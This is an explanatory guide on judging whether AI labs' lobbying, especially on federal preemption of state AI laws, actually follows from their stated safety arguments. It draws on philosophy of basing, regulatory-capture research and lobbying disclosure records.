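# How to check whether an AI lab's policy advocacy follows from its stated safety reasoning

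## What is being checked, and why it is difficult

AI labs are companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, that develop the most capable AI models. Their policy advocacy is their effort to shape the law on those models by lobbying legislators, answering agencies' requests for comment, drafting bills, making political donations, working through trade associations and arguing in public. Much of this advocacy comes with stated safety reasoning, which claims that AI poses some danger and that a particular law, exemption or trade restriction would reduce it. The request and the reason are often both on record, but there is usually no record of whether the lab makes the request because of that reason.

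Suppose a lab already tests its models, before release, for whether they could help someone build a biological weapon. It asks a legislature to require the same tests of every company that trains a model above a certain size. If the tests work, the law would reduce a real danger. It would also add almost nothing to the lab's costs, while its rivals would have to hire staff and delay releases. An expert interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) said that large companies may want regulation to require what they already do, because this spares them new compliance spending and forces competitors to match them. A lab worried about weapons and a lab worried about competitors could submit the same draft, so the text of the bill cannot reveal the lab's motive. Better evidence would come from situations in which the two worries would lead a lab to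 propose different drafts.

Five laws and bills come up repeatedly in these disputes. Several of them use "frontier" to refer to the most capable models at a given time.

- The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI; Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, quote its stated purpose, to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights.
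- California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed baseline documentation and review on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*.
- California's SB 53, a 2025 law, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
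- New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, sets similar duties.
- The FRONTIER Act is a bill in the US Congress for federal rules on frontier models.

### Three questions

People who argue about a lab's sincerity tend to run three questions together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One question is whether the safety argument's premises, if true, favour this policy over the alternatives. Anyone with the argument and the bill can work on that without knowing who wrote either. Another is whether the lab acts as it would if it believed the argument. A lab fails here if it says no one should release a certain class of model without outside testing, and then releases one without it. The last question is whether the lab holds the position because of the argument, so that it would hold a different one if the argument failed.

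Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A lab can break its own rule and still be right that everyone needs it, much as a smoker can be right about the dangers of cigarettes. A lab can also act consistently for reasons unrelated to safety. The lab with the weapons tests already does what it wants the law to require, which we would expect whether or not safety is its motive. And a lab's leaders may sincerely act on an argument that doesn't support their bill. Critics who show that a lab is hypocritical have answered the question about conduct, but they often write as if they had answered the other two.

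### Load-bearing and post-hoc reasons

The question about cause resembles one in philosophy about the reasons for which people hold beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* says this relation holds between a reason and a belief if and only if the reason is one for which the person holds the belief. Ye gives an example in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*. Anna and Barry both have excellent marks and believe they will get an A, but Anna believes it because of the marks and Barry because he hopes it is true. Their evidence is equally good, so inspecting it won't reveal this difference. Two labs with the same test results can likewise back the same bill for different reasons.

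Philosophers disagree about what it takes to hold a belief because of a reason. On causal theories, the reason must produce or sustain the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a dispositional account, on which a person bases a belief on a reason roughly when losing the reason would dispose them to revise or drop the belief. That account is the most useful here because it gives us something to look for. A reason is load-bearing, then, if the lab would drop or change its position without it.

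Asking whether a lab would have taken the same position without its stated reason can mislead in two ways. The test can miss a real reason if another would have been enough on its own (overdetermination). It can also pick out a cause that was never a reason. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga imagined someone who sees Sylvia, gets rattled, spills hot tea on his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing her caused the belief but was not evidence for it. Similarly, a lab's warnings might alarm the press, reporters might ask why it supports no legislation, and the lab might endorse a bill to stop the questions. It would not have endorsed the bill if it had never issued the warnings, but the risks they described were not its reason for doing so.

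A person can also have a good argument for a belief without holding the belief because of it. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined a superstitious lawyer who believes his client is innocent of one murder because the cards say so. The lawyer then finds a complicated, correct proof of innocence, but he wants so strongly to see the killer caught that only his faith in the cards sustains his belief. Lehrer thought the proof could still give the lawyer knowledge, but the philosopher Alvin Goldman found that unconvincing. Similarly, a lab's policy team can write an excellent paper supporting a position that the chief executive took for commercial reasons and would keep without it. However good the paper is, it is not load-bearing by the definition above.

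The paper would be a post-hoc reason, one supplied for a position that was reached, and would be kept, on other grounds. The nearest philosophical idea is rationalization. *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) describes it as a mismatch between the grounds people offer for a belief and its real causes, and gives self-interest as an example of such a cause. Self-interest makes someone favour a conclusion, then biases their search for justifications and their assessment of the ones they find. The person need not be lying and may find the justification entirely convincing.

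The definition needs both "reached" and "would be kept" because the role a reason plays can change over time. *Rationalization is rational* (Cushman, 2019) observes that people who make up a rationale for something they have done often then adjust their beliefs and desires to match it. A lab could adopt a safety argument as cover, hire people who believe it, make promises based on it, and some years later be unable to drop it. A founding conviction can also fade while the position it produced remains official policy. Finding that the commercial interest came before the safety argument is therefore some evidence about the lab's current reasons, but well short of proof.

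A lab's founders, investors, lawyers and policy staff can also agree on a position for different reasons. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that some people in industry genuinely support regulation, but that others with more self-interested goals can co-opt their positions, by accident or on purpose. Calling a reason load-bearing for a lab is therefore a claim about how the lab decides, namely that without that reason, the people who set the position would have chosen a different one.

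### Why a bad motive does not refute a policy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the evidence for it. Investigations of motive are prone to this mistake. If the lab with the weapons tests admitted that it only wanted to slow its rivals down, the tests would still catch just as many dangerous models. Conversely, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues in *What is "Rationalization"?* that someone who reasons with the wrong goals is still rationalizing, however sound their justification. A lab's sincerity or insincerity therefore doesn't show whether the law it asks for is a good one.

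It is legitimate to consider a lab's motives when listeners must take something on trust. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know the limits of their own knowledge turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies supplying this expertise have interests of their own. A lab's stake in the answer is a good reason to discount internal results that no outsider may see, but if the lab publishes its test and results, others can repeat the work and disregard who did it first. Motive is also relevant to omissions, because a lab may give a valid argument that its bill is better than no bill while leaving out a third option that would be safer still and would cost it more. The question about support therefore has to include the alternatives.

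### Capture, bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation is shaped to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. In the classic model, which the economist George Stigler set out in 1971, established firms support strict rules such as licences because the rules keep newcomers out. Wei and colleagues use a broader definition, in which capture occurs when industry influence on policymakers results in a policy outcome that goes against the public interest. Under this definition, weakening a rule can be capture as much as tightening one, but a policy that serves the public interest is not capture even if industry lobbied for it.

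Their typology sorts captured outcomes by whether the damage is in the content of a policy, in its enforcement (such as exceptions for particular companies), or in the regulating institutions (such as an agency with no money to act). It then sorts the means of influence into fifteen mechanisms.

| Group | Mechanisms in Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction |
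| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; revolving door between industry and government |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload |
| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status |
| Indirect capture | Influence through academics, private regulators, public relations or the media |

Neither condition depends on motive, so a lab could be sincere and still capture a regulator, or lobby cynically for a rule that serves everybody. Applying the definition does require a view of the public interest, which is contested. Across 17 interviews in early 2024, experts from outside the AI companies named 14 different goals for regulation. Most of them did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many worried about the level of industry influence.

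Birhane and colleagues offer a newer and longer list of 27 mechanisms, and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. They do not claim to measure how much capture occurs. The most common justifications they found were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Danger from AI was not among these, so safety is only one of the reasons companies give. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has pointed out that we cannot infer capture just because a rule matches a company's wishes, and Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) repeat his point in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. They studied 2,664 public comments on US federal AI policy and found little support for the idea that comments alone let industry swamp regulators with technical information. Comments from businesses contained less evidence than other comments of the same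 length.

The economist Bruce Yandle described how people can support the same rule for public-spirited or commercial reasons. When he began working on proposed federal regulations in 1976, he found that some industry representatives feared losing costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains this with the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers support them because their legal competitors must close for the day. Both groups gain, and regulators are content because the law is easy to administer. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called the theory "perhaps novel but crude".

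The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours private governance of AI over state regulation, applies the theory to AI, casting safety advocates as the Baptists and the leading AI companies as the bootleggers. It grants that many advocates are sincere and that the alliance need not be cynical. The theory fits imperfectly in one respect, because Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists were separate people, and an observer could ask each group what it wanted. A lab that sincerely fears its own technology and also profits from the rule is both, and it has good reason to mention only its safety concerns in public.

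### Two suspicions that point opposite ways

One persistent suspicion is that AI labs use safety arguments to push for rules that burden their rivals. Labs have a clear incentive to do so. The R Street Institute argues that firms under intense competition may turn to the state for protection, and that compliance costs tend to fall hardest on smaller companies and new entrants. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI argues more broadly in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "regulation should never come from industry", because a sport needs referees who are not also players.

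Critics accuse labs of behaving this way more confidently than the evidence supports. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, notes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory barriers against competitors in recent decades. Only three of the interviews by Wei and colleagues touched on using AI policy to affect competition. One of those experts thought labs were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not commercialised their products, a reason that weakens as their sales grow. Another said that barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. That is true for start-ups at the frontier, but less so for large rivals or companies that build on open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download). The accusers also have interests. Wei and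 colleagues doubt the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as one example.

The other suspicion is that labs use the language of safety to keep binding rules away. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between technology that helps a company avoid existing law and efforts to change the law. They count safety evaluations, which test what a model can do, as efforts to change the law. Labs present these tests as rigorous enough to base voluntary commitments on, in the form "if a model reaches this capability, we will add these safeguards". Yet labs also call the science of testing "nascent". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote about SB 1047 that this was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

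A lab can hold both claims without contradiction, because a test may be good enough for a company policy that managers can revise next month but too immature to fix in a statute that might stand for years. This argument supports a flexible law better than it supports having no law, so it only partly settles whether the lab's safety reasoning supports its advocacy. On the question of cause, Yew and Judge note that calling an argument a pretext can hinge on intentions, so they examine how companies frame these techniques and what legal effect the techniques can have. They do not argue that the techniques fail to protect anyone. Their analysis gives good grounds for suspicion but leaves open whether Anthropic would have accepted a more prescriptive SB 1047 had the science been mature.

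Anyone who loosely suspects a lab of wanting both to burden its rivals and to avoid regulation can explain whatever it does. Support for a strict rule looks like an attempt to keep rivals out, and support for a mild one looks like an attempt to escape regulation, so no position can count in the lab's favour. Each suspicion can be tested only where it predicts something the other does not. A lab that seeks to burden its rivals should lose interest in a bill once an amendment exempts them. A lab that seeks to avoid rules should prefer a voluntary version of a rule even where the binding version would hurt its rivals more.

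## Writing the safety argument down so that it predicts policies

Before looking at a lab's lobbying, a researcher should work out which policies the lab's safety argument requires, permits and rules out. This requires writing the argument down premise by premise, because labs publish their reasoning in pieces and leave some steps unstated.

Several US states regulate AI, and many people in the industry want Congress to replace this "patchwork" with one federal standard that overrides state laws on the same subject. Lawyers call this preemption. Some people defend it as a way to make AI safer, others as a way to save companies money. When a bill would serve one of these goals but not the other, an advocate's position on it can help us tell which goal motivates them.

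### Choosing the statements

The best sources are those a lab could not easily disown, such as essays signed by its chief executive, its published safety policy, and its testimony and formal submissions to government. An employee's remark on a podcast may help to interpret these sources but shouldn't replace them.

RAND, a research institute, developed a method for similar work while helping the US Army with its long-range plans. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes how the team identified the assumptions behind those plans. They read the planning documents and questioned the people who had written them, and they also recommended consulting speeches, articles and testimony. The Army was still revising its doctrine, so they used only documents published by September 1990. Labs revise their positions too, so a researcher should pick a cut-off date.

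In the dispute over state laws, the argument a critic can test depends on which documents the critic chooses. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly defended preemption in 2025 by saying that conflicting state laws would slow innovation, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI. A critic who tested these companies on a safety argument that year would mostly have been testing an argument made by others.

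Two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, made the safety case more fully in June 2026. They wrote in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government) that AI risks "don't stop at state lines" and that protection should not depend on a person's zip code. OpenAI moved closer to this view a month later. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, presented state laws on frontier models as a common baseline for a national standard.

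### Listing the premises

In its strongest form, the safety argument for preemption has six premises:

1. The most capable models could cause catastrophes, and legal duties on their developers reduce the risk.
2. The risk crosses state lines, because a company builds a model in one state and people use it in all fifty.
3. Federal agencies have expertise that states lack, especially on weapons and national security.
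4. The federal standard would protect people at least as well as the state laws it replaced.
5. The standard would be in force before the state laws lapsed.
6. Letting states add stricter rules of their own would make people less safe.

The conclusion is that Congress should replace state laws on frontier models with one standard. Supporters state the first three premises. The researcher may have to supply the others, since the conclusion doesn't follow without them.

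The sixth is the least obvious. If the worry is that people in Ohio lack protections that Californians have, a federal minimum would fix it while still letting California go further. Stopping California from doing so needs another reason. The best reason is probably that few people can run a serious test for biological weapons risk. If each state required a slightly different test, those people would spend their time reformatting results instead of looking for dangers. A fair researcher includes this reason even if the lab never stated it. Otherwise the lab may fail the consistency check only because the researcher reconstructed its argument badly.

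There needs to be a limit on adding premises to a lab's argument, because almost any position would follow from a suitable premise, such as "every state AI law makes people less safe". A researcher may add that premise, but must then hold the lab to everything it implies, including opposition to California's SB 53.

### Removing premises one at a time

Dewar and colleagues called an assumption "important" if negating it would significantly change an organisation's plans. In a later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar renamed these assumptions "load-bearing" and described them as the ones a plan's success most depends on. The Army, for example, expected to fight alongside other countries' forces and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but this assumption was not important because the Army's plans would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The plans also assumed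 that the Army's long-range weapons would work, and the whole concept was at risk if they didn't.

We can treat the argument for preemption in the same way, by deleting each premise in turn and asking what still follows.

| Premise removed | What follows without it |
|---|---|
| 1. Legal duties reduce a serious risk | No safety case for state or federal rules |
| 2. The risk crosses state lines | Each state could protect its own residents |
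| 3. Federal agencies have more expertise | One standard still follows, but states could help to run it |
| 4. The standard is at least as protective | Preemption would weaken protection in the strictest states |
| 5. The standard is in force in time | Preemption should wait |
| 6. Extra state rules do harm | A federal minimum is enough |

Federal expertise matters less than its prominence in public debate suggests, because the case for one standard survives without it. The case does depend on all three of the premises that supporters tend to leave out. Dewar and colleagues found something similar when they identified 23 assumptions behind the Army's concept. Fifteen were explicit, but when they looked back over a sample, only the unstated ones seemed important.

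Premise 5 is already causing problems in practice. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned that OpenAI's proposed federal framework could remove state laws before the federal system could function, partly because there is no agreed way to measure several of the dangers it covers. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July 2026, may have a milder version of the same problem. Its preemption section has no delayed start date, but the responsible official would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for labs' safety frameworks (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

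Deleting premises shows which ones the argument needs. It doesn't show whether the lab relies on the argument, so the next step is to derive predictions about the lab's behaviour.

Dewar suggests showing the finished list to outsiders and telling them it includes every load-bearing assumption the planners could think of. Outsiders often notice something obvious that is missing. A researcher could send the list to the lab and to one of its critics.

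### Deriving the predictions

Labs also give reasons for preemption that have little to do with uniform protection. One is the cost of complying with many different laws. Another is federal expertise. OpenAI has warned of "mission creep" by the states and said that highly technical reviews belong with federal experts, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Each of these reasons gets its own column and is treated the same way as the safety argument.

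| Proposal | Safety through uniformity | Compliance cost | Federal expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block state laws, with no federal standard | Oppose | Support | Oppose |
| Block state laws in return for voluntary federal review | Oppose | Support | Support only for technical reviews |
| Strict federal standard that replaces state laws on the same subjects | Support | Support if it costs less than the state laws | Support |
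| Federal minimum that states may exceed | Prefer to no federal law | Oppose | Support if states leave technical reviews alone |

The first row, blocking state laws with nothing in their place, separates the reasons best. A company worried about cost has a reason to support it, because having no rules is even cheaper than having one set. The goal of protecting everyone equally doesn't support it, because people would become equal only by some losing the protection they had. Federal expertise doesn't support it either, because the experts would have no rules to apply.

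Cost also predicts something that isn't in the table. A lab should object less as states copy one another's laws if the expense comes from differences between those laws, but not if it comes from the duties themselves.

The safety argument is compatible with many positions, such as opposing a badly drafted federal bill or urging states to align their laws while Congress deliberates. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) described Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, as the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed. He still judged it net-negative as written because it would override so many state laws. So opposing a particular federal bill doesn't show that a lab never wanted a strong one.

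### When the reasoning predicts nothing

Some statements can't fail this test because they are compatible with every bill. A lab could say it supports "thoughtful regulation that keeps people safe while preserving innovation" whether it backed or opposed the moratorium, and whether there was a strict standard or none.

Dewar and colleagues offer a useful way to spot such statements. They found that statements reflecting a choice were more revealing than statements expressing a quality. We can learn something about the world an army expects from "We will stress offensive operations", because the army could have stressed defence. We learn very little from "We will produce the highest quality soldiers", since no army sets out to produce bad ones. For each sentence in a lab's argument, a researcher can ask which real or plausible bill it would oblige the lab to oppose. If there is none, the entry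 should be "no prediction".

That entry shouldn't count as a pass, because the vaguest lab would then do best. It shouldn't count as hypocrisy either, because the researcher would have created the contradiction by reading a vague statement more precisely than the lab wrote it. It is better to ask the lab which policies it would oppose, and to report that its reasoning is untestable if it won't answer.

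### Fixing the predictions first

The researcher should date the premises and the table of predictions and give a copy to someone else before opening the lobbying record. The table should list what would count as a miss for each prediction.

Someone who already knows that a lab backed a ban on state laws can choose the premises to suit a verdict. A hostile analyst can leave out premise 6 so that the lab looks inconsistent, and a friendly one can strengthen it until the ban follows. Both arguments would look reasonable. Analysts could not do this if they had to commit to the premises before knowing what the lab had done. It would be better still if they also didn't know which lab wrote the argument.

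It is too late to do this properly for 2025, because anyone who follows AI policy knows roughly where the labs stood. The comparison below illustrates the method, but it should persuade us less than a prediction about a bill Congress has not yet considered.

### The labs and the 2025 moratorium

In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, with no federal standard to replace them, as part of President Trump's "Big Beautiful Bill". The attempt failed, but by November House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, possibly through the annual defence bill (Alvarez 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" that month. In December he issued an executive order that aimed at a "minimally burdensome" national policy (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient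 for AI Preemption*).

Anthropic opposed the moratorium. The Future of Life Institute records that it lobbied against the bill and that Dario Amodei argued for leaving states free to set transparency and safety standards. By April 2026 the company was backing state transparency bills while also calling for a federal standard, according to Axios' *What AI CEOs still don't get about Washington*. The safety argument predicts this pattern, and a desire to minimize compliance costs predicts the opposite. However, Anthropic already published a safety framework, so a state law requiring one added little to its work. Its own draft federal bill, which became public in October 2026, would override some state laws, which is consistent with the safety argument only if the federal rules are at least as strong.

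OpenAI's position in 2025 fits the safety argument badly. In March it proposed exempting companies from state rules on frontier model security if they voluntarily let the federal government review their models. Lehane said part of the incentive should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff" (Insurance Journal, 2025). The company also sought relief from 781 proposed state bills in exchange for voluntary data sharing, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Preemption Request Highlights State Laws’ Downsides*. Companies can leave a voluntary scheme, so this would not have given the public the assured protection that premise 4 requires. Compliance costs explain the request more easily than the safety argument does.

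In an August letter, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating or contradicting other democracies' rules. It pointed to the European Union's code of practice for AI models, which it intended to sign, and to its commitment to federal testing. A company could want states to match existing rules out of concern for safety or to reduce its costs. But Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Meta were pressing the White House and Congress that same month to block state regulation.

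The moratorium would be consistent with a safety motive if these labs believed that every state AI law makes people less safe, but that belief fits poorly with what companies said about SB 53 after California enacted it. A November 2025 letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) quotes OpenAI as "pleased" that the law created a path to harmonisation with federal rules, and lists Meta among the companies that welcomed the law's direction.

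Google and Meta differ because their requests matched their reasons. They said fragmented laws would burden companies and slow innovation, and they asked for preemption. This may be a poor reason to leave people without state protections, but it would be wrong to accuse either company of betraying a safety argument it hadn't relied on.

### Positions in late 2026

OpenAI has changed its requests most. In September 2026 it asked Congress for mandatory national rules. It also asked California to toughen a law it had once fought, according to Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*. The safety argument predicts support for binding rules, but the company may simply have concluded that it could no longer get preemption without them. Stan also notes that OpenAI's president was helping to fund a political group that spends heavily on overriding state rules. His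 donations are not company policy, but they are a reason to keep the question of the company's motive open.

The content of the September request doesn't settle it either. The Next Web observed that a well-resourced lab already does everything on OpenAI's list, and argued that smaller companies would struggle to comply. But Forkast's *OpenAI Endorses California Safety Bills* (2026) reported that the national rules OpenAI wants would exempt start-ups and open-weight models. If so, OpenAI is less likely to have made the request to burden small rivals, although the rules would still apply to large ones.

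The FRONTIER Act would require more. Developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to submit to audits by government-licensed auditors. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and developers that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million a day. In return, states could no longer impose new duties on developers over catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting. They would keep their laws on child protection and their own purchases of AI, among others. A lab that wants uniform rules for the sake of safety should accept a bargain roughly like this.

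Industry reactions to such audits may be useful evidence if we know whose views they represent. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that the auditing regime in the earlier draft put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That objection doesn't establish what any one member thinks. For Google and Meta, a researcher should look for a statement on the FRONTIER Act in the company's own name. If there isn't one, the researcher should record that company's late-2026 position on a strong federal standard as unknown.

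By mid-September, no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The midterm elections could still bring a federal standard (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), so there is time to record predictions for the Congress that sits from January 2027. Two possible amendments to the FRONTIER Act would be especially informative. If Congress removed the preemption clause and kept the audits, a lab motivated by safety should still prefer the bill to nothing, while a lab motivated by cost should turn against it. If Congress removed the audits and emergency powers but kept preemption, the first lab should oppose the bill and the second should support it.

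## Collecting what the lab asked for

After recording the predictions, the researcher can search the lobbying record for requests specific enough to compare with them. "Lobbied on AI legislation" is too vague because it fits every motive in the table on preemption. An entry such as "Asked the committee to drop the audits and keep the preemption clause" is more useful because it is inconsistent with at least one of those motives.

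No single source shows both all of a lab's lobbying and what the lab asked for. Lobbying disclosures, which are required by law, cover most of a lab's direct contact with legislators but give few details. Letters, comments and draft bills contain the requests themselves, but many never become public. It makes sense to start with the disclosures, which show where and when a lab was active, and use them to decide which documents to look for.

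| Source | What it contains | What it leaves out | How to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal lobbying reports | Topics, bills, lobbyists' names, total sum | Side taken, money per topic | The Senate's free online database |
| California filings | Bills lobbied, total payments | Side taken, though committee analyses often list it | The Secretary of State's Cal-Access site; the legislature's bill pages |
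| New York filings | Bills, offices lobbied, payments | Side taken | The state ethics and lobbying commission's site |
| EU Transparency Register | Yearly cost within a range, EU laws of interest, memberships | Side taken, exact sums | The register's website |
| Comments to agencies | The full request and the reasons for it | Anything said in private | Regulations.gov or the agency's own site |
| Freedom-of-information releases | Emails, meeting notes, papers sent to officials | Whatever the agency withholds | A written request to the agency |
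| Campaign finance reports | Donations, spending on candidates | Policy requests, some donors | The Federal Election Commission's site |
| Trade association letters | The association's request and reasons | Which members agree | The association or the legislative committee |
| Leaked drafts | Exact wording | Whether the draft is current | The press |

### US federal reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires quarterly reports on federal lobbying, filed on a form called the LD-2. A company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying spending, and each outside firm it hires files a separate form reporting the firm's fee. Both forms list the topics, any bills, the lobbyists' names, and the chambers of Congress and agencies they contacted. Reports are due 20 days after the quarter ends.

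The main gap in an LD-2 lobbying report is that it doesn't show which side the company took or how much it spent on each topic. Two labs could file identical entries on the FRONTIER Act even if one wanted tougher audits and the other wanted none.

Some entries are even vaguer. Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reports that the lobbying firm Brownstein Hyatt Farber Schreck described its work for the chipmaker Nvidia as issues "related to international trade in the semiconductor industry". Around that time, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to sell AI chips to China, and lawmakers dropped limits on such sales from the annual defence bill. Nvidia had an obvious interest in both decisions, but the entry would be equally accurate if the firm had lobbied only on tariffs.

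Counting keywords across thousands of filings may not get around these gaps. cainhillier tried it in *Feeling the Elephant* to find out which groups were lobbying Congress on which AI issues, with mixed results.

A filing from the last quarter of 2024, for example, shows that Microsoft paid $60,000 to West Front Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm. A single entry covers AI, cloud computing, supply chain security, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A count of filings that mention AI would include this one and might attribute the whole $60,000 to AI, when the true figure could be most of that or almost nothing. The filing also has separate entries on antitrust and on two patent bills, which cainhillier's search missed, although both subjects matter to companies that build AI.

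Adding more keywords doesn't help much. A search for "antitrust" returns many filings unrelated to AI. "Safety" can mean protecting children from harmful content or preventing an AI system from acting against its developers' intentions, and a large technology company may well lobby on both. Preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025, and cainhillier found that nearly all the earlier filings on it in that Congress concerned financial institutions. A chart of "preemption lobbying" would therefore make the campaign against state AI laws appear to start earlier than it did.

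Bill numbers are more reliable search terms, but they fail when Congress includes an AI measure in a larger bill. The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws was part of the "Big Beautiful Bill", so a company that listed that bill may have cared only about the bill's tax provisions. A researcher studying one lab can feasibly read every filing by hand, including those of its outside firms, and copy each entry in full.

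### What spending totals can show

Journalists usually report total lobbying spending first because totals are easy to compare. The figures below come from two Axios articles, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), except for the Nvidia figure and the more precise Anthropic figure, which come from Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026).

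| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google | $2.9 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.6 million | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | Close to its 2025 level | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.0 million | $1.2 million |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter, more than any other Big Tech company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That was barely above the $5.8 million it spent in the same quarter a year earlier, according to *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025). Spending by the AI specialists grew much faster, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spending about $7.5 million, up 23% from the second quarter and 61% from a year earlier. Those figures come from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), a review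 of the new filings by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

These numbers do not all belong to one series. If $7.5 million was a 23% rise, the three companies must have spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the table's figures add up to only $4.42 million. Comparing POGO's third-quarter total with the table would therefore show a rise of 70% instead of 23%. The Albanian news site 24 ore's *Nvidia, Anthropic dhe OpenAI shënojnë tremujorin rekord të lobimit në Uashington* (2026) put the third-quarter total at nearly $6 million, which is closer to the table's series, though it is a weak source. The discrepancy may come from double counting. A company's own total already includes what it paid outside firms, so adding those firms' reports would count the fees twice. A researcher should take every quarter's figure from the original filings and write down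 the counting rule.

Broader totals need the same care. The $20 million first-quarter total in Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) covers 11 companies and their trade associations. Bloomberg Government calculated that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. Since filings don't divide a fee among topics, any such figure depends on how the analyst treats contracts like Microsoft's.

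Spending totals show how much effort a company puts into lobbying and when it increased that effort. Anthropic spent $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 and more than four times as much a year later. The increase shows that Washington had become more important to the company, but not whether it was lobbying for or against regulation.

Anthropic also had other reasons to lobby. In early 2026 it was in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. Axios reported that its first-quarter filing listed defence procurement, supply chain risk and "acceptable use policy". In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline. Some of the extra money probably went on these problems, so it would be a guess to attribute the whole increase either to buying favourable rules or to investing in safety.

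Comparing companies is no easier. Meta spends about three times as much on lobbying as Anthropic, but it also lobbies on encryption, children's online safety and moving data across borders. The filings don't show which company spends more on AI lobbying.

People who know Washington well sometimes make claims that lobbying filings can't support. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, an advocacy firm, said in *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* that Anthropic's money was "concentrated on export controls and safety standards", while OpenAI's was weighted toward copyright, energy and infrastructure. The filings list those topics but not how much was spent on each. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". Spending totals don't show which side the money supports,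 and POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight.

### Antitrust in the third-quarter filings

A topic in a filing is most useful as a lead. According to Gold, antitrust was among the subjects on which AI labs lobbied in the third quarter of 2026. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so labs that agreed to slow down together might be breaking it. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" is the administration's phrase, and implies that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Senators had also tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

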